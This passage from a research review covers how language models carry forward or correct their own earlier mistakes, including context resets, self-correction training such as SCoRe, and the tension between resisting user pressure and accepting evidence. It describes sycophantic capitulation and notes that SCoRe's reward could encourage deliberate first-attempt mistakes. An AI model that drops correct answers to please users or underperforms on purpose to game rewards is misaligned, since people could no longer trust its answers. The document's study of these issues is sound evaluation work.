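| Model | Complete instruction | Divided instruction | Divided, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 67.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 58.7 | 85.0 |
| Phi-4 | 90.4 | 52.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 37.4 | 65.7 |

The resets seem to recover nearly all the lost performance, but something else may have caused part of the gain. Khalid and colleagues took the figures in the first two columns from the earlier study and ran only the version with resets themselves. They also report that GPT-4o reset about once every 51 user messages, while a problem has about six. If that average reflects all the conversations, at most 12 percent of them contained a reset, so resets could have raised the average score by at most 12 points. GPT-4o's reported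 score across five tasks rose by 24 points, from 51.4 to 75.6. Differences in the samples or the set-up would have to explain the rest.

A smaller test compared ways of timing resets in Llama-3.1-8B. On function calls, resets triggered by uncertainty raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for a reset every five messages and 4.5 for resets at random. The uncertainty trigger also used the fewest resets, but the test had only 50 questions per task. A confident mistake may not raise entropy, so this trigger is likely to miss some of the errors that a model is most likely to stick to.

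*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) bases the decision on the user's words instead. Before each reply, a separate model called the analyser reads only the user's messages and writes out what the task requires. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with those requirements. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the requirements and an account of the work it judged correct.

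On difficult programming conversations, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 15.8 to 64.4 percent. The researchers had selected hard cases, so ordinary conversations would probably improve less. When they let the analyser read the assistant's replies while it worked out the requirements, accuracy was lower than with no intervention on two of three tasks. Telling the analyser to rely only on the user's stated requirements did not fully recover the lost accuracy.

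A separate reviewer can therefore adopt a mistaken interpretation from reading it. The analyser had a different job from the assistant whose words it read, which supports the view that earlier text influences a model just by being in the context. This may also explain why the second Gemini instance in the Pokémon runs, which read the same context as the player, caused some of the player's fixations.

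### What a reset can lose

The same method did not help when the assistant's turns contained the state of the task. In tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use tools, leaving out those turns reduced success to zero for every model because it also removed the results of the tool calls. The analyser avoided this collapse, but no version of it beat the full history, and the version with the fewest resets scored 7 to 12 points lower. When the researchers planted correct facts in assistant turns, most were lost after a reset.

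Ordinary conversations can break in the same way, since a request to "sharpen sentence 2" makes no sense without the draft. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that their resets drop everything the assistant contributed, and that repeated rewriting can change the meaning of the user's request. Each reset also needs two extra model calls.

Good replies can help a model remember instructions. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gave models a history written by GPT-5.5 and then removed the assistant's side. In one kind of task, the benefit of this history disappeared, apparently because the replies had restated conditions that were easy to miss. In another, the models kept nearly all the benefit, which suggests that their own earlier replies had misled them. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) replaced old replies with correct answers and found that scores could rise, but not always noticeably, and that models quickly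 copied the brief style of the replacements.

A summary avoids some of these losses, but an accurate summary also preserves the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant has wrongly assumed that a customer's prepaid balance is zero, a faithful summary will include the zero balance but not the details that might have exposed the mistake. In *Agentic Context Management*, faithfully summarising the history did not match the improvement from rebuilding the requirements, even with more computation. *MT-OSC* (2026), which condenses chat history as it grows, used significantly fewer tokens than the full history without a significant change in performance. Condensing is therefore useful for saving money, but this result is weak evidence that it removes mistakes.

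### What to keep, verify, restate and discard

No study has tested a complete procedure, but the results suggest that deletion should come last. A developer should first save the exact text of the user's messages, tool results, and any draft or code still in use. They should also save a plain list of failed attempts, because an agent without this list may repeat them.

The next step is to verify the claims that later work depends on. Where possible, the check should use something other than a model's memory, such as a calculator, a test of the code or a reliable document. When only a model is available, it should answer open questions without seeing the draft. A strong model from another developer is a better second reviewer than another copy of the same model. An agent should also read the file or database directly, because Pakhomov and colleagues showed that correcting only the history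 can make matters worse when the stored value is still wrong.

The restatement should start with requirements taken only from the user's messages. It can then list verified results and any known errors the agent still has to fix. Unchecked claims should stay marked as unverified, since a short summary can otherwise make a guess look like a settled fact.

It is reasonably safe to discard the assistant's old explanations, abandoned plans and superseded answers only after that. A new, self-contained request may need none of the history. If a message refers to something the assistant wrote, the developer should keep that reply. If the reference is unclear, they should keep at least the last exchange.

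## Training models to revise what they have written

Training can make a model more likely to correct a mistake that stays in its context. Most written text contains few examples of such corrections, because authors usually delete the mistakes they notice.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on text that included mistakes and their corrections. A program generated school-level word problems with step-by-step solutions, in which each step names a quantity and calculates it from earlier ones. The arithmetic was easy, so the usual mistake was to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. The program inserted these premature steps at random, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then by a correct step.

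The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, a model trained on error-free solutions got 78 percent right, while a model whose training solutions had a 50 percent chance of an inserted mistake at each step got 94 percent right. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the second model had seen fewer problems.

Even after training on mistakes, the model usually wrote correct steps, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation. When each step in the training data had a 20 percent chance of a mistake, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

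Ye and colleagues also used a probe on models trained only on error-free solutions. It detected with 99 percent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. When a model started on a quantity that wasn't ready, the probe detected the mistake about 60 percent of the time, just after the model had written the quantity's name. They suggest that the model starts the calculation only at that point, which makes the missing inputs easier to detect. An earlier part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that a probe could detect some mistakes before the model wrote its first step, so not every sign of error is a reaction to written text.

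Detecting mistakes did little to correct them. When software deleted each step that the probe flagged and had the model try again, accuracy rose only from 78 to 80 percent. LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, gave between 63 and 79 percent when applied to the solutions with corrections. Updating all the weights gave 88 percent but took as much training as the original run. Ye and colleagues conclude that correction is a separate skill that models should learn in pretraining.

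These mistakes were artificial, and each was corrected immediately. The training included no examples of returning to an error several steps back, or of correcting an answer that a user had already read.

### SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method used to train Google's Gemini models to revise a complete answer. The model gets two attempts at each problem. Before the second, it receives a prompt saying that the first might contain an error, whether or not it does.

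They first tried supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 1.5 Flash's own attempts at mathematics problems. One version used only conversations in which the model had successfully corrected itself, and another paired wrong answers with correct ones. The last two columns of the table give percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
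|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning failed because the models often changed little or nothing in their second attempt, and because they had practised on mistakes from before the training, which differed from their new ones. As training on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones, a form of exposure bias. A model can also be good at correcting another model's mistakes but not its own. In a programming test, a model trained on paired answers repaired 59.8 percent of faulty programs written by another model, close to SCoRe's 60.6 percent, but its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent when it revised its own programs.

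Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its current mistakes, but it has a shortcut. A model can learn to give the best possible first answer and then repeat it, which may earn just as much on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes. SCoRe discourages this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus,

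α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, the two attempts together earn 3 when the model corrects a mistake, 2 when both answers are right, 0 when both are wrong, and −1 when the model spoils a correct answer. A correction therefore earns more than two correct answers, which could encourage deliberate mistakes in the first attempt. There is no sign of this in the mathematics results, where first answers became more accurate.

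On mathematics, the second attempt lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer correct answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave correct answers alone. On programming, most of the gain came from corrections, which rose from 7.9 to 15.2 percent of problems, while spoiled answers fell only from 4.9 to 3.0 percent.

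After this training, the model benefited from seeing its first answer. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a majority vote improved accuracy by 7.4 points when all the solutions were written from scratch and by 10.5 points when half were revisions of the other half. But Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision and always prompted it to revise. Their results don't show whether it would interrupt itself to correct an answer that nobody had questioned.

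### Training for conversations

Developers have since trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning on much longer texts, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in such models. Researchers have more recently turned to conversations in which the user gives instructions in pieces, and Li and colleagues list several methods from 2026 that train models for them.

*MAIGO* (2026) uses self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions it makes when given a better prompt. The model first writes replies in a divided conversation. Training then moves the predictions it makes from the original history closer to those it makes from a cleaned history. In the Suez example, the model might give 1869 a probability of 30 percent when the history includes its earlier mistake and 80 percent when it doesn't. Training would raise the 30 percent towards 80. Because the model wrote the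 replies itself, it practises on its own current mistakes, as in SCoRe. Lin and colleagues also use distillation, but take the reference predictions from a standard version of the context.

This kind of training could also teach a model to ignore useful replies. Programming scores fell when Li and colleagues neutralised earlier replies, possibly because those replies had contained usable code. A model trained to match the predictions it makes without such code might use the code less even when it is available. *MAIGO* does not use cleaned histories as its reference for every turn, which may limit this effect.

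*Breaking contextual inertia* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to align a model's answers in a conversation with the answers it gives to the complete instruction, which are usually better. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy and Abstention Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for answering correctly and for holding back until it has enough information. Holding back could keep a wrong early answer out of the conversation history. The training starts with easier examples and moves on to harder ones.

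These methods suit tasks that have a complete version or a checkable answer. They offer less guidance when a user raises a debatable objection, because there may be no agreed answer to train towards.

### When training makes models refuse good corrections

Developers have good reason to train models not to give in to pushback. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested chemistry models by telling them that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22 to 32 percent of their correct answers and fixed only about 6 percent of their wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones.

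But training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of resistance separately in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had answered a question correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note supporting the correct answer.

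The researchers then used preference optimisation to train the models to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as changes in percentage points. "Gives in" is the share of correct answers lost under pressure, and "accepts evidence" is the share of wrong answers corrected after a reference note.

| Question set | Gives in, resistance training | Accepts evidence, resistance training | Gives in, joint training | Accepts evidence, joint training |
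|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (calculations) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, resistance training prevented more good corrections than capitulations. On PopQA, it reduced capitulations and increased good corrections. Joint training improved both measures on three of the four datasets, but it was less successful in some other models. Qwen3-8B, which seldom capitulated before training, improved on both measures on only one dataset.

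Some of the loss on EX-FEVER may come from the test. A claim has only a few possible verdicts, so a model that changes its answer after any message will often seem to accept evidence. Training it to stop changing answers would then lower both rates. Ma and colleagues did not test a neutral second message, which would have shown how often this happened. This explanation is less likely for AQuA, where a random change seldom gives the correct result. Resistance training reduced accepted corrections on AQuA by 53.2 points when the user presented the note as a personal opinion, and by 18.3 points when it was presented as a reference note. The model seems to have learned to discount what users say, even when they are right.

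Many of the same neurons and attention heads contributed to both giving in and accepting evidence, which may explain why suppressing one behaviour often weakens the other. Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.90 between sycophancy and useful updating across open models and mitigations.

### Resistance and receptivity

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found the same trade-off with prompts instead of training. Its 23 open models answered questions alone, then again after reading that several peers all disagreed. The trade-off is between resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when the peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when the peers are right.

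Five prompts that required an immediate answer raised resistance at the expense of receptivity, apart from one that barely changed resistance. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, a published prompt called Reflection raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. If the model is right and its peers wrong in a share a of cases, and the reverse holds in a share b, the net change in accuracy is about

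7.9a − 15.3b.

The prompt therefore helps only if a is nearly twice b. The researchers also wrote a prompt that told models to decide on the merits, without favouring either side. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

Averaged over the models, the results for the five prompts and for no special prompt lay close to a single downward-sloping line on each of three question sets. Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model answering immediately can use only its own answer and its peers' answers. A prompt can make it trust one more than the other, but provides no new evidence about which is right.

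Reasoning can provide such evidence. In mathematics and the physical sciences, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 when the models worked through a question before answering. In subjects that depend mainly on recall, neither changed clearly. On harder science questions, which the models could rarely solve, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity by 10 points. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) likewise reports that the trade-off depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. A tool or a reliable document might help where a model can't work out the answer, but Hussain and Nielbo didn't test this.

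### A target and a test

A well-trained model should revise an answer when evidence or a new calculation warrants it, whoever wrote the earlier text. Authorship can still matter, since a draft from an unreliable source deserves more suspicion. But if two drafts are identical and equally reliable, the model should treat them the same, even if only one is in the assistant's turn.

A test of this target has to include cases where the model should change its answer and cases where it shouldn't:

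| Next message | Earlier answer is right | Earlier answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral remark | Keep it | Correct it if a new check reveals the error |
| Objection without evidence | Keep it, after checking if necessary | Correct it if a new check reveals the error |
| Sound evidence | Keep it | Correct it |
| False or irrelevant evidence | Keep it | Don't adopt the answer it supports |

The last row is needed because Ma and colleagues used only notes that supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would have done very well on their measure of updating. The neutral remark shows how often answers change anyway, and a set of fresh answers provides the redraw baseline.

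Each case should include a role swap. The model should write some of the answers and the experimenter should write others, because training on one kind of mistake may not carry over to another. Researchers should also report firm and uncertain answers separately, and test the model with and without a chance to reason.

Test objections should differ from those used in training. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that "Are you sure?" changed more answers than an emotional appeal in one model and fewer in the other. Grading also needs care, because searching replies for the correct answer's text underestimated capitulation by 18 to 24 points in the same study. If the correct year is 1869, a reply such as "It was 1859, not 1869" would pass that search even though the model had abandoned the correct answer.

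Finally, the test should measure accuracy on fresh questions before and after training. Resistance training also changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers, raising it by 7.8 points on PopQA and lowering it by 7.1 points on EX-FEVER. A model that gives in less often may still be less useful if more of its first answers are wrong.
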